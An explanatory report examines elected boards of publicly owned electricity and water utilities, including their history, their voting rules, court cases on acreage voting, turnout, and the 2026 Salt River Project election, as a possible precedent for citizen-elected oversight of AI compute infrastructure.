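# Elected boards of publicly owned utilities as a precedent for citizen-elected AI governance

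## What elected utility boards are, and why they bear on AI

An elected utility board is a group of people whom voters choose solely to govern a publicly owned electricity or water supplier. Such boards run the electricity systems of Omaha, Sacramento, much of rural Nebraska and many counties in Washington State, as well as hundreds of water districts in California. They are the exception even among publicly owned utilities, most of which answer to a city council or a board that local politicians appoint.

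Elected utility boards bear on artificial intelligence as a precedent for how citizens could elect the people who oversee AI infrastructure. They are a fair candidate for the nearest working example because voters already choose the people in charge of large, expensive and technically difficult facilities of a kind that private companies also build and run. Voters in some places have done this for about ninety years.

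Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Training the model and using it afterward both require compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house, power and cool them. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and a large data center can draw as much electricity as a city. Private companies own most of this equipment. Whoever controls it has considerable influence over which models get trained and who can use them, which is one reason to ask whether the people in charge should be elected.

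### Kinds of utility and who governs them

The American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned electric utilities, reports in its *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026) that 1,998 such utilities served more than 55 million people in 2024 and had 15.0 percent of U.S. electricity customers. Another 13.2 percent belonged to 859 electric cooperatives, and 66.2 percent to 174 investor-owned utilities. Most publicly owned utilities are small. Nearly half have 2,000 customers or fewer, and only 30 have more than 100,000.

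| Kind of utility | Owner | Governing body | Who sets prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal utility | A city | City council, or a separate board (usually appointed) | The council, the board or both |
| Public power district or public utility district (PUD) | The district, a local government of its own | Elected board | The board |
| Water or irrigation district | The district | Elected board, appointed board, or a county or city body | The governing body |
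| Electric cooperative | Its customers, as members of a private non-profit | Board that the members elect | The board, in most states |
| Investor-owned utility | Shareholders | Directors who represent the shareholders | A state public utility commission |

The division of power between council and board in a municipal utility is often unclear. A Nebraska Energy Office report from around 2000 noted that even in Nebraska cities with a separate utility board, the council generally has the final say on budgets, rates and long-term debt. Similarly, in Los Angeles, the mayor appoints the five commissioners of the Department of Water and Power and the council confirms them, but the rate changes they propose take effect only once the council approves them. The conference paper *Grassroots Democracies?*, a critical history of public and cooperative power, argues that this division makes it hard for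 residents to tell who is responsible.

A district is simpler. It is a special district, a local government with one function and its own boundaries, and its board has no council above it. The Omaha Public Power District has eight directors and the Sacramento Municipal Utility District has seven, each of whom represents one part of the service area. (Sacramento's name is misleading: the utility is a district with an elected board, and the city council does not run it.)

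A cooperative's customers also elect its board, but a cooperative is a private body. According to the Nebraska Energy Office, the state's laws on open meetings and public records apply to power districts and municipal systems but not to cooperatives. Cooperative members do have some right to information. *About Washington Public Utility Districts*, from the Washington Public Utility Districts Association, lists state audits, open meetings and public records among the duties of a PUD.

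An investor-owned utility's directors work for shareholders, and its customers usually cannot go elsewhere, so the state appoints or elects a commission to approve its prices and major investments. The Nebraska Energy Office described this regulation as a substitute for competition. In all but eight states, at the time of its report, the commission had no authority over the rates of municipal or cooperative utilities. An elected utility board therefore runs the business and is also supposed to protect customers from it, two jobs that the private model splits between a company and a commission. The public accepts the lack of a separate regulator on the theory that voters fill that role. *Grassroots Democracies?* makes the same point about taxes, from which these utilities are largely exempt, and treats any failure of local control as more serious because of the exemption.

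### How common elected boards are

The most direct figures on how publicly owned electric utilities are governed come from the American Public Power Association's *Public Power Governance Survey* (Buttel, 2025). The association sent its questionnaire to about 1,900 utilities in early 2025, and 284 answered. A city council or its equivalent governed 57 percent of those that answered, an appointed board 28 percent and an elected board 11 percent. The rest had mixed boards or another arrangement.

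Utilities chose whether to respond, so these shares of respondents are only a rough guide to the whole sector. Utilities with fewer than 1,000 customers are underrepresented, making up 15 percent of respondents but close to 30 percent of all publicly owned utilities. Only 2 percent of these small respondents have elected boards, compared with 24 percent of respondents with 20,000 to 40,000 customers. Reweighting the answers by utility size lowers the elected share from 11 percent to about 8. We still can't tell whether utilities with elected boards were more likely to respond, and some size classes have fewer than twenty respondents, so the survey can't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly one in ten".

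Ownership makes a larger difference than size. Cities own 95 percent of the utilities that responded. The other 5 percent are state, county, tribal and district utilities. Buttel reports that almost all of these have an elected board, a board with both elected and appointed members, or a unique arrangement.

The reason is mostly structural. A city that owns an electricity system already has an elected council, which can run the system itself or pick others to do it. A power district, however, is a separate government under state law, and its territory may include several towns and the farmland between them, so there is often no existing body whose voters match the district's customers. Electing a board from the service territory, as Nebraska's power districts do, creates such a body.

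States can also fill a utility board in other ways, as California's water districts show. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2002), which advises the California legislature, counted 1,286 districts that delivered water, treated sewage or controlled floods in 1997–98. In 351 of them, a county board of supervisors or a city council either governed directly or appointed people it could remove at any time. The other 935 were independent, which means their boards were either elected or appointed for a fixed term, so the number with elected boards must be somewhat lower.

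The Legislative Analyst's Office also described what a community gains and loses with a separate water board. Members who deal only with water have time to learn the subject, and candidates who campaign only on water give voters a clearer idea of what they are voting for. County supervisors and city councillors have less time for water, but they can weigh it against housing, revenue and other community needs that a separate board may not know about. The office found no statewide problem with either structure and thought that the personalities on a board and the quality of its staff could matter more than how its members were chosen.

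### Where the boards came from

Elected power boards spread in the 1930s as a by-product of a fight over who should own electric systems. Nebraska's cities had largely won that fight already. According to Nebraska Studies' *The Need for Public Power*, the state had 11 municipal systems and 43 private companies in 1902, and 282 municipal systems and 56 private companies by 1926. But fewer than 5 percent of farms had electricity in 1920, because private companies saw no profit in running lines to scattered customers. Meanwhile, holding companies, large firms that had merged many smaller power companies, were buying municipal systems that could not afford to replace their equipment. Nebraska's voters responded in 1930 by approving new ways for public systems to raise money.

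In 1933 the legislature went further with its Enabling Act, which let 15 percent of the eligible voters in an area petition for a decision on a publicly owned utility, according to YES! Magazine's *Community-Owned Energy* (2015). Over the next ten years Nebraskans set up 16 public power districts and 35 rural electrification districts, according to Nebraska Studies, and by 1949 no investor-owned utility was left. The Nebraska Power Review Board's *About the NPRB* calls the state's suppliers "consumer-owned," which is more accurate than the common label "all-public-power state" because the Nebraska Rural Electric Association's *About Our Members* lists nine cooperatives among its 35 members.

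Washington's boards began with a 1929 petition by the Washington State Grange, a farmers' organization, which collected more than 60,000 signatures for a law that would let rural communities form their own utilities. The legislature did not act, so the proposal went to the voters, and 54 percent approved it in 1930, according to the Washington Public Utility Districts Association's *History of PUDS in Washington*.

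That law, the Washington State Legislature's *Power and Water Districts* (1931), closely tied ownership to election. A county's commissioners could put the creation of a PUD on the ballot, and had to do so if voters equal to 10 percent of the last general county vote signed a petition. A simple majority of those voting could create the district. On the same ballot, voters across the county elected three commissioners to run it, one living in each third of the county. The district's commissioners could then build or buy power plants and lines, or take them from a private company by condemnation, which forces a sale at a price a court sets. They could not condemn a utility that a city or town owned. They set their own rates, "free from the jurisdiction and control" of the state officials who regulated private utilities.

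Private companies fought the early districts hard. After the state supreme court upheld the law in 1936, the Grange campaigned county by county, and by 1940 voters had created PUDs across most of the state. Washington now has 28, of which 24 supply electricity and 19 provide water or sewer service. Voters in Asotin County, angry at the price of water from a private company, created the most recent one in 1984. The district took over the company through condemnation and began operating in 1987.

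Federal support, as well as elections, helped build these systems. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 offered credit for rural power projects, and the Bonneville Power Act of 1937 gave public bodies and cooperatives first claim on cheap electricity from federal dams in the Northwest. Many PUDs still buy most or all of their power on those terms.

The movement's most famous slogan, "democracy at the grassroots", came from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity across the Tennessee Valley, and whose directors were appointed by the president. David Lilienthal was one of its first directors and became its chairman in 1941, as Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* recounts. He used the slogan to describe the agency in a 1944 book, arguing that local people did much of the planning and that the cooperatives and city systems distributing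 TVA power were under popular control. *Grassroots Democracies?* finds that the agency operated largely free of public control at every level, co-opting local interests more than it shared decisions with them. It also finds that some of the local utilities were responsive to their communities while others had insulated or corrupt boards, and traces the difference partly to the rules that lawmakers wrote for them.

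### Owning, regulating and advising

For an elected body, "overseeing" AI infrastructure could mean owning and running a facility, regulating one that somebody else owns, or advising whoever is in charge.

Ownership gives a utility board control over what to build, whom to hire and what to shut down. In a 1989 referendum, Sacramento voters used the power to shut something down themselves, closing Rancho Seco, a nuclear plant that their utility district owned and its board wanted to keep open. *Grassroots Democracies?* attributes the result mainly to the plant's high costs and poor performance, and less to worries about safety.

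Regulators control a utility less directly than its board does. Washington's legislature created a railroad commission in 1905 that could inspect company records, hold hearings and set fair rates, according to the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *History of the Commission*, and the state later brought electric and gas companies under similar oversight. Such a commission can refuse a price increase, but it does not hire the company's managers or operate its plant. Voters elect the commissioners in some states, but most states appoint them. The roles of board and regulator can also overlap. Nebraska's elected boards set their own rates, but they need approval from the Nebraska Power Review Board, whose five members are appointed by the governor, before they build a new power plant.

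Advice is the weakest of these powers and is not very common among public utilities. In Buttel's survey, 10 percent of respondents had a citizens' advisory committee, most often to discuss rates, budgets or sustainability. These committees were more common under city councils (14 percent) than under elected boards (6 percent), perhaps because an elected board is already meant to represent citizens.

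The utility record's relevance to AI depends on this distinction. The record is most relevant to a public data center with an elected board. Some government would first have to build or buy the data center, much as the PUDs had to acquire their power lines. An elected body with authority to inspect or license private AI developers would be closer to a public utility commission, so utility boards are weaker evidence about how it would behave. Some utility boards already fall between these two cases. Google has data centers in the Omaha district's territory, and the district's elected directors have to plan for the electricity those data centers use, though the district owns none of the chips inside.

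## Who may vote for a utility board

Registered voters in a Nebraska power district or a Washington public utility district (PUD) can vote for its board, whether they own or rent their homes. Only landowners can vote in many water districts in the western United States and in Arizona's Salt River Project (SRP), one of the country's largest public electric utilities. Some of these also give owners more votes for more land. Who can vote affects whose interests a board has reason to protect, and the U.S. Supreme Court has left states a lot of freedom to set the voting rules.

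### Residents, landowners and acres

In Nebraska, residents of a power district with subdivisions vote for their own subdivision's director and, in some districts, also for directors who represent the whole territory (Nebraska Revised Statutes, *32-512. Public power district; public power and irrigation district; board of directors*, 2023). *The Water District and the State* (Owen, 2024), a Yale Law Journal study of western water districts, reports that Washington's PUD law does not require voters or commissioners to own land either.

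Water districts began with a similar rule. California's Wright Act of 1887 let local people create irrigation districts, with boards elected by registered voters. Large landowners objected because they would pay much of the cost. A Colusa newspaper asked that year whether it was right for "the men with no holdings at all except a cigarette holder" to dictate to someone with thousands of acres. State legislatures soon offered another model, in which landowners vote in proportion to the land they own, as shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.

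The formulas vary widely. Owen cites one kind of California district that gives landowners a vote for each dollar's worth of land, and another that gives them a vote for each hundred dollars' worth. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes (2011), irrigation districts could allow one vote for up to 40 acres, two for up to 160 acres and three for anything larger. The Arizona Legislature's *48-1713. Qualifications of electors; acreage voting; definition* allows one vote per acre in another type of district, up to a limit of 1,280 votes for two square miles. Kansas's rural water districts restrict voting to landowners but don't weight their votes.

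Not everyone who can vote for a board can serve on it. In most California irrigation districts, all registered voters can vote, but state law requires directors to own land, so tenants who oppose the board must find a sympathetic landowner to run against it.

### One person, one vote, and the exception for water

The legal challenge to these rules rested on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection of the laws. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that this guarantee requires state legislatures to represent voters equally wherever they live, a principle known as one person, one vote. *Avery v. Midland County* (1968) extended the principle to local governments with general powers, so a county could no longer elect its governing body from districts with very unequal populations. *Hadley v. Junior College District* (1970) extended it to elections for people who perform public functions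 in state or local government, including college district trustees.

A body with a single function was therefore not automatically exempt. But the Court in *Hadley* left room for an exception where officials' duties were far removed from normal government and affected some groups much more than others.

The Supreme Court used that exception three years later in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973). The district stored and delivered irrigation water in California, and landowners voted in proportion to the assessed value of their land. One company, J.G. Boswell, held a controlling share of the votes. The challengers included a rival landowning family and residents without land, many of whom had suffered flooding partly caused by the district's decisions.

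According to Owen, the majority upheld the voting rule for two reasons. First, the district had the narrow purpose of supplying water for farming and did not exercise "normal governmental" authority. Fewer than a hundred people lived there, and it had no towns, shops or hospitals. Second, its actions disproportionately affected landowners, because it charged its costs to land in proportion to the benefits each owner received.

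Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that corporate voters controlled the district and that flood control made it much more like an ordinary government than the majority admitted. He pointed out that the district had held no election since 1947 because everyone knew who would win.

*Ball v. James* (1981) extended the exception to SRP, which had also begun as an irrigation project but had become a major supplier of water and electricity to the Phoenix area. It used income from electricity to subsidize water for farms. A federal appeals court had struck down its acreage voting. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, reasoning that such districts were "essentially business enterprises" that chiefly benefited landowners and had become public bodies in name so that they could borrow cheaply. The majority also thought landowners bore a special burden, because only they had put capital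 into the project and only they were subject to its power to tax land by the acre.

Justice White, who had joined the majority in *Salyer*, dissented. He called it "strained logic" to treat supplying water and electricity to several hundred thousand people as a narrow function. SRP could levy taxes and take property by eminent domain, it paid no state tax, and Arizona's statutes described it as a governmental body. White's account of SRP's purpose fits the facts better than the majority's. The majority's point about landowners' special burden is stronger, but it shows only that landowners had something extra at stake. Customers without land still had to pay whatever prices the board set.

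*Ball* allows acreage voting but does not require it. Justice Powell, who was in the five-justice majority, stressed in a separate opinion that the Arizona legislature could change the rule at any time. State courts have sometimes been stricter. In 1978, Idaho's supreme court rejected land-weighted voting for an irrigation district that had become mainly an urban supplier, much as SRP had. In 1984, Washington's supreme court held that an irrigation district could not charge small landowners while denying them any vote. But in 2006, Arizona's supreme court let a district restrict its board to agricultural landowners even though most of its land was no longer used for agriculture.

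A state that created a special district to own a public data center might invoke this exception too. It could argue that the district was a business with a narrow purpose, and give votes only to the people who financed it or bought its computing power. A court might not agree, but after *Ball* it isn't safe to assume that everyone who lives near such a facility would have a constitutional right to vote for its board.

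### What a vote is worth at the Salt River Project

SRP consists of a private association, formed in 1903, that delivers water and a public district, formed in 1937, that sells electricity. The example below is about the district, whose board sets electricity rates for 1.1 million customers, according to Axios' *Turning Point Action turns focus to SRP board election*.

To vote in 2026, a person had to own qualifying land in the district, live in Arizona and be registered to vote there, according to SRP's *2026 Election Fact Sheet* (2026). Someone appointed by a family trust to vote its land could also qualify. Voters choose the president, the vice president and ten of the fourteen directors, who each represent one voting area, by acreage. The other four are at-large directors, who represent the whole district, and each landowner has one vote for each of those seats.

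Suppose a house on a fifth of an acre and a 100-acre farm are in the same voting area, and each has one owner who is eligible to vote. A renter lives nearby.

| Person | Votes for the area's director (by acreage) | Votes for an at-large director |
|---|---:|---:|
| Owner of a house on 0.2 acres | 0.2 | 1 |
| Owner of a 100-acre farm | 100 | 1 |
| Renter | 0 | 0 |

The farmer has as many votes as the owners of 500 such houses in the acreage contest, but only as many as one homeowner in the at-large contest. According to SRP's *Elections FAQ*, a couple who own the house jointly split its acreage vote, so each has a tenth of a vote for the area's director, but each has a full vote for an at-large director. The renter has no vote in either contest, even if the renter pays the electricity bill.

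Owners of less than an acre have had fractional votes only since 1969, under the Arizona Legislature's *48-2383. Acreage system of voting*. Vote totals can therefore include fractions. In the unofficial count for April 2026, one candidate won a board seat by 77.03 votes to 53.09.

With totals that low, one large holding can decide an election. The Energy and Policy Institute's *SRP landowner games 2024 race to elect preferred candidate* reports that shortly before the 2024 election, a landowner moved almost 240 acres from a limited liability company, whose land carries no votes, into a trust, whose land can carry votes. The landowner's votes made up the vast majority of the winning candidate's total. After the election, the land went back to a company.

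Both SRP's board and the state legislature would have to agree to change the system, and in March 2026 neither had shown interest, according to Energy Central's *In Arizona, an Electric Utility Holds an Election*. Since then, the anonymous campaign site Not Our Water (2026) has proposed capping or abolishing acreage votes, and it argues that the change would be easy because SRP already counts votes both ways in the same election. Democrats won control of the legislature in November 2026, but the plans that Beck (2026) describes in *'Times are going to change'* are for Arizona's groundwater rules, not SRP's elections.

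### How widespread landowner voting is

SRP is unusually large, but many water districts in the rural West also restrict voting to landowners. Owen compiled the rules for 69 types of water district in 17 states. For 35 of those types, only owners of land or water rights can vote, with small exceptions, and every state has at least one such type. All of the states except California restrict voting in irrigation districts to landowners. A tenant in rural Nebraska or Washington can vote for the board of the local electric utility but not for the board of the local irrigation district.

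These figures count types of district. One type may include a single district and another hundreds, so the table does not show that landowners control half of all western water districts or half of the water. Owen also concentrates on rural and mixed areas, whereas large western cities more often get their water from a city department or a district with popular elections.

Some landowner voting is also a fairly recent, deliberate choice by lawmakers. Between 1968 and 2000, California's legislature passed a series of laws that replaced popular voting with landowner voting in eleven irrigation districts.

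Districts with these electorates have taken on new powers. In 2014 California passed a law that required local agencies to reduce groundwater pumping to a sustainable level. Water districts formed many of these agencies, alone or with other bodies, and began regulating aquifers that also supply household wells, including the wells of some people who cannot vote for the districts' boards.

To map the result, Owen and a student looked up which bodies held the seats on each agency's board. They gave a body 1 point if it was a private company or if only landowners could vote and serve, 5 if all registered voters could vote but only landowners could serve, and 10 if all registered voters could do both. An agency's score is the average across its seats. For example, an agency whose seven members come from bodies with scores of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10 and 10 has a score of 33 / 7, or about 4.7.

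The map shows that landowner-dominated bodies have major roles in most of the state's groundwater basins. They are most common in the San Joaquin Valley, which also has the worst groundwater problems. The scores are a fairly crude measure, as Owen partly acknowledges, because the point values are a matter of judgment and an average does not show whether one group has a majority on the board.

The effects are harder to establish. Owen cites a forecast that thousands of wells would fail under the plans local agencies submitted in 2020, leaving between 46,000 and 127,000 people with less water or none. The state later rejected most of the San Joaquin Valley plans. Owen thinks it plausible that managers would have protected more wells if the people using them could vote the managers out, but says the agencies are too new and too few for a statistical test.

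The valley has both the heaviest overpumping and the most landowner control, so the two would overlap on a map even if voting rules made no difference. Residents without land might not all vote for less pumping, because making pumping sustainable could take 500,000 to 900,000 acres out of cultivation and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, some of which those residents presumably hold.

### Should votes follow the stake?

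The best argument for acreage voting is that it gives control to the people who took the risk. In 1903, by SRP's account, settlers in the Salt River Valley pledged their land as collateral for a federal loan to build a dam and a system to deliver its water. If the project failed, they could lose their farms, while a neighbor without land would lose much less. Settlers with larger farms also pledged more. The same reasoning applies to an irrigation district that pays for its canals by charging landowners, including those who voted against joining. Without weighted votes, people who pay little could commit their neighbors to large debts.

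This works reasonably well for a district like the one the Court described in *Salyer*, where few people live and landowners bear the costs, but much less well for SRP today. Someone who bought a house in Phoenix last year can vote despite having pledged nothing to build the dam, while a tenant who has paid SRP's electricity bills for thirty years cannot. When SRP used electricity income to subsidize irrigation water, customers who couldn't vote helped pay for water delivered to voters.

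Acreage is also a poor measure of how much someone depends on a district. A family whose only well is about to run dry may have more at stake than the owner of a large field, who gets more votes.

Owen would make districts choose whether to allocate votes like a company. Those that do should accept a company's obligations, including state price regulation when they sell electricity or drinking water, and should give up government grants and some of their legal immunity. SRP allocates votes much as a company does, but no public utility commission regulates its prices. In theory its voters regulate them instead, but that doesn't protect customers who cannot vote.

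Irrigation does not seem to need landowner voting either. Most of California's irrigation districts have elected their boards by popular vote for decades, and the farms they supply have survived. Owen does not expect popular voting to transform the other districts. Small single-purpose bodies attract little public attention, so a few well-organized people could still dominate them, and many rural voters would probably support farming interests anyway.

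### People affected but outside the boundary

Giving every resident an equal vote would still leave out people who live outside the district. An aquifer can extend under many districts, and pumping in one can lower the water in wells outside it, whose owners have no vote there. At SRP, too, a customer's land must lie inside the official boundaries to carry a vote, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *SRP board election* notes that not everyone in the service area is eligible.

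Western states generally let landowners and existing boards set district boundaries, and a board has a financial reason to leave out places that would be expensive to serve, which are often poor communities with old pipes. Five mostly minority communities in the San Joaquin Valley joined with two small service districts to form their own groundwater agency. Its territory is six separate patches, each surrounded by agencies that water districts control. In Oregon, a water district planned to flood land owned by farmers outside the district who did not want to give it up. A court rejected the plan in 2023, though on other grounds.

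The same difficulty would be much greater for a board that oversaw frontier AI. The people a model affects can live anywhere, but the board's voters would probably live near the chips or in the state that paid for them.

Larger districts are one remedy. Owen points to Nebraska, which created regional groundwater districts across the whole state and did not use landowner voting. A state can also appoint some members of a local board, which gives people elsewhere in the state at least indirect representation. Joint planning between neighboring agencies can also help, but it depends on who gets the seats. One groundwater plan in the San Joaquin Valley covers many cities and three counties, yet five of its six group representatives are water districts or a body made up of water districts and private companies.

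Each remedy has a drawback. A larger district includes more of the people its decisions affect, but dilutes the votes of those affected most. State appointees answer to politicians who have many other concerns. Owen accepts that a district's boundaries can't perfectly match the area its decisions affect, and argues only that the mismatch in western water districts is far larger than it needs to be.

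## How many people vote and how many seats are contested

Most people who can vote for a utility board don't, and many board members take their seats unopposed. Three measures describe the problem. Turnout is the share of eligible voters who cast a ballot. Roll-off is the share of those voters who leave a particular contest blank. The contested share is the share of seats for which more people run than can win.

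Suppose a power district has 100,000 eligible voters and elects its board in November, on the same ballot as a presidential race. If 60,000 people vote and 15,000 of them skip the utility contest, turnout is 60 percent, roll-off is 25 percent, and 45 percent of eligible voters help choose the board. If the district votes in April instead, with nothing else on the ballot, roll-off is close to zero, but perhaps only 5,000 people vote, or 5 percent of those eligible. In either month, if only one candidate runs, that candidate wins regardless of how many people vote.

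### Seats that never reach the ballot

A seat on a local water board in California's San Joaquin Valley appears on the ballot only if at least two people run for it. Weiner (2018), in *Untapped Opportunity*, studied how often seats go uncontested in the 142 special districts that manage water in Fresno, Kern, Kings and Tulare counties. The study comes from the Community Water Center, which campaigns for safe drinking water in the valley. County records had gaps, so Weiner phoned the boards between October 2017 and March 2018 and asked whether each current member had faced an opponent in the most recent election for the seat. She got answers for 109 boards.

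Of the 565 seats on those boards, 491 (87 percent) were uncontested, although the study's separate counts for two kinds of board add up to 492. Another 16 seats were vacant, and 57 had been won in contested races. Seventy-five of the 109 boards had not held an election in four years. On five boards, every member had faced an opponent, and these boards accounted for 25 of the 57 contested seats. On the other 104 boards, about 6 percent of seats were contested.

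On boards that supply drinking water, 82 percent of seats were uncontested, compared with 94 percent on boards that deliver water to farms and dairies. Voters in Kern County had chosen 22 percent of their drinking-water directors in contested races, compared with 4 percent in Tulare County.

Some of these answers depended on board staff's memory, which is a weakness. The absence of 33 boards probably didn't make elections look less competitive than they are, since 14 of those boards had disconnected phone numbers and a board that nobody can reach is unlikely to have competitive elections. The larger limitation is that the figures describe small rural districts in four counties and can't be applied to a large power district such as Omaha's or Sacramento's.

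### Turnout when a utility votes alone

The broadest turnout figures come from electric cooperatives, which are private but also have elected boards. *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) uses U.S. Department of Agriculture voting data for 2006 to 2011 and reports that more than 70 percent of cooperatives had turnout below 10 percent. Its publisher, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, campaigns for local ownership.

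Turnout averaged 4 percent at Roanoke Electric Cooperative in North Carolina, 17 percent at Farmer's Electric in Iowa and 31 percent at the Kauai Island Utility Cooperative in Hawaii, one of the highest rates in the country. Small, remote cooperatives typically reached 20 to 30 percent, while those around large cities were often below 5 percent. One Missouri cooperative regularly reported more than 90 percent, but that figure is a poor measure of participation because the cooperative's rules let a board committee cast votes for some members who had not returned a ballot.

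Turnout can be low even when a seat is contested. In 2009, Randy Wilson, a folk musician, ran for the board of Kentucky's Jackson Energy Cooperative, the first person to challenge a sitting member in the cooperative's 71 years. He collected more than 500 signatures to get on the ballot, appeared on local radio and made the front page of the newspaper. Fewer than 2 percent of members turned out, and Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151. The count included hundreds of proxy votes.

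Turnout at Arizona's Salt River Project (SRP) was lower still for many years. Phoenix radio station KJZZ (2016) reported that 3,520 people voted in the power district's 2016 election, beating the record of 3,179 set two years earlier. More than 600,000 people were eligible to vote in SRP's elections, so even the record turnout was well under 1 percent.

SRP also makes voting harder than most governments do by requiring voters to request a ballot. Its spokesman said in Fronteras Desk's *SRP Election Results Show Status Quo* that an eligible owner may not live at the property, so SRP would not know where to send the ballot. Randy Miller, then a board member, blamed this rule and poor publicity for low turnout in Fronteras Desk's *Once again, the turnout for Salt River Project board elections is low*. About 14,000 people had received early ballots for the 2024 election when Miller spoke, but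 only about 7,500 ballots were cast, so close to half of the people who requested a ballot did not vote.

### What the date of an election does

The date of an election has a large effect on turnout. In *Municipal Institutions and Voter Turnout in Local Elections* (2003), Zoltan Hajnal and Paul Lewis compared California cities and found that holding a city's election on the same day as a national one raised turnout more than the other institutional changes they considered. In *Who Votes* (2022), Hajnal, Vladimir Kogan and Agustin Markarian wrote that this usually about doubles turnout. They also found that when California cities moved their elections to November of even years, the electorate came to resemble the population more closely in race, age and party, especially in presidential years.

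Election dates also affect what elected bodies do. Sarah Anzia argued in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011) that members of an organized group with a lot at stake vote whatever the date, so they make up a larger share of voters when turnout is low. She tested this on school boards, where teachers' unions are usually the strongest group, and found that districts with off-cycle elections paid experienced teachers over 3 percent more than districts that voted alongside state or national elections. Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen reached a similar conclusion in *Election Timing and Public Policy* (2011) by studying California school districts that had changed their election dates.

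None of these studies examined utility boards, but Anzia's reasoning should apply to them. The organized group might be farmers, employees or developers instead of teachers. The size of the effect could be quite different, because teachers are numerous and a school board sets their pay directly.

November elections also have drawbacks. Many of the added voters came for the presidential race and know little about the utility, so some will skip the contest and others may choose a familiar name. Justin de Benedictis-Kessner's *Off-Cycle and Out of Office* (2018), on mayoral elections, found that incumbents had a larger advantage when cities voted on the day of national elections. For utilities that share a ballot with national races, as the Omaha Public Power District does, roll-off (the share of voters who skip the contest) is more informative than turnout, which largely depends on the other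 races.

SRP is at the other extreme, with roll-off of roughly 1 percent. In April 2026 its voters, who have to make an effort to get a ballot, cast about 36,000 ballots and 35,556 votes in the race for one of the at-large seats.

According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B.1131*, cities and other political subdivisions must move their elections to a statewide election date if voting on another date has significantly reduced turnout. The 2024 bill proposed repeating any election in which fewer than 25 percent of eligible registered voters took part. SRP's power district is a political subdivision of the state, but it still holds its elections in April. Moving them to November would be complicated because only landowners can vote, and they would need a separate ballot even on the same day.

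### The Salt River Project election of April 2026

About 36,000 people voted in the 2026 election on or before April 7, nearly five times as many as in 2024. Some waited two and a half hours in line.

Two slates competed. The Clean Energy Team wanted more solar, wind and storage, and its candidate for president was Sandra Kennedy, a board member and former state utility regulator. The other slate, Elected Leadership for SRP, promised affordability and reliability and wanted to keep natural gas in the mix. Its candidate was Christopher Dobson, who also held office at SRP. The utility expected to need at least double its generating capacity within ten years, partly to supply data centers. Members of the clean energy slate had voted against major gas projects and against a rate increase in 2025, according to Newsday (2026).

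The candidates' positions were closer than their supporters suggested. Tyler Bowyer, chief operating officer of Turning Point Action, described the race as "commonsense candidates" against "radical environmentalists" in Axios' *Rival slates vie for seats on board that sets SRP energy rates* (2026). Turning Point Action is the political arm of Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organization that Charlie Kirk co-founded. It backed Dobson, who had nevertheless voted for solar and wind at SRP and told Plautz (2026), in *Turning Point shakes up Phoenix utility race*, that "the economics are clear and solar is cheap".

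#### Who paid

Turning Point appears to have spent the most. Bowyer said it had put "millions of dollars" into the race, according to Phoenix New Times' *Google claws back money from Turning Point-aligned PAC in SRP election*. Outsiders can't easily check its spending because, the article notes, the group's tax status exempts it from much of the reporting that political action committees (PACs) must do. Turning Point began registering voters and knocking on doors in the summer of 2025, and Bowyer said it had hundreds of people working full time by March 2026.

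A business PAC, Arizonans for Responsible Growth, endorsed the same slate and ran its own campaign. It told Plautz it could spend more than $500,000, but had raised $219,000 by early March. *Who Picks the Board That Governs Your Power?* (2026), a campaign site, lists the donors and cites the PAC's filings. John and Sara Travise, two candidates the PAC opposed, paid for the site. By the end of 2025 the construction company Willmeng had given $52,551. Its vice president, Jimmy Lindblom, founded and chaired the PAC. VW Connect, a utility contractor, gave $25,000.

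Google gave $25,000 too. SRP supplies its data center in Mesa, but Google had promised to run entirely on carbon-free energy by 2030, which made its support for the slate opposing the clean energy candidates awkward. In February 2026 Google asked the PAC to remove its name from campaign materials and return at least part of the money. Lindblom said the company didn't want to be "in the middle of all this". EdgeCore, a data center developer, contributed at least $10,000 while exploring a new site on land that Dobson's family owned. Plautz also names NextEra Energy, a large power company, as a donor, but gives no amount.

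The clean energy slate also had national money, from the Jane Fonda Climate PAC, which the actress founded to elect climate advocates. The Democratic women's group Arizona List and the labor group Worker Power supported the slate too, according to Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026). *Turning Point turbocharged this Arizona utility race* (Plautz, 2026) describes the Fonda PAC's contribution as "big money support" but gives no figure, so we can't say which side spent more in total. If Turning Point's "millions" means at least $2 million, the group alone spent more than $55 per ballot cast.

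#### Who won

The clean energy slate gained two seats and an 8–6 majority among the power district's directors. Dobson won the presidency, and Barry Paceley, from the same slate as Dobson, won the vice presidency. The totals below come from SRP's *2026 Unofficial District Election Results Summary* (2026).

| Contest | Votes counted by | Clean energy candidate | Business-backed candidate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
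| President | Acreage | 3,994.40 | 5,401.07 |
| Vice president | Acreage | 3,527.85 | 4,530.90 |
| At-large seat 12 | Person | 23,384 | 12,172 |
| At-large seat 14 | Person | 23,054 | 12,496 |
| Area 4 | Acreage | 77.03 | 53.09 |
| Area 6 | Acreage | 779.54 | 525.57 |
| Area 8 | Acreage | 897.92 | 695.75 |

(A third candidate for vice president received 1,304.07 votes.)

The same landowners across the whole district elected the president and the at-large directors. They preferred the clean energy slate by nearly two to one in the at-large races, where votes were counted by person, but gave Kennedy about 43 percent in the presidential race, where votes were counted by acreage. *Acres flipped the only races Clean Energy lost* (2026), a page on the campaign site Not Our Water, concludes that the counting rule alone decided the top two offices. That is probably right, although some people may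 have voted for both Dobson and a clean energy director, and SRP does not publish how many individuals voted for each presidential candidate.

The clean energy slate also won all three contested area seats, so acreage did not always favor the business-backed side. In Arizona Capitol Times' *Clean energy majority takes over SRP board, Turning Point falls short*, Autumn Johnson, who directs an Arizona solar industry association, said the slate had concentrated on those areas while Turning Point put too much effort into the top offices and at-large seats. The slate's candidate won Area 4 by 23.94 votes, less than the weight of one 24-acre holding. If that candidate had lost, the directors would have split 7–7.

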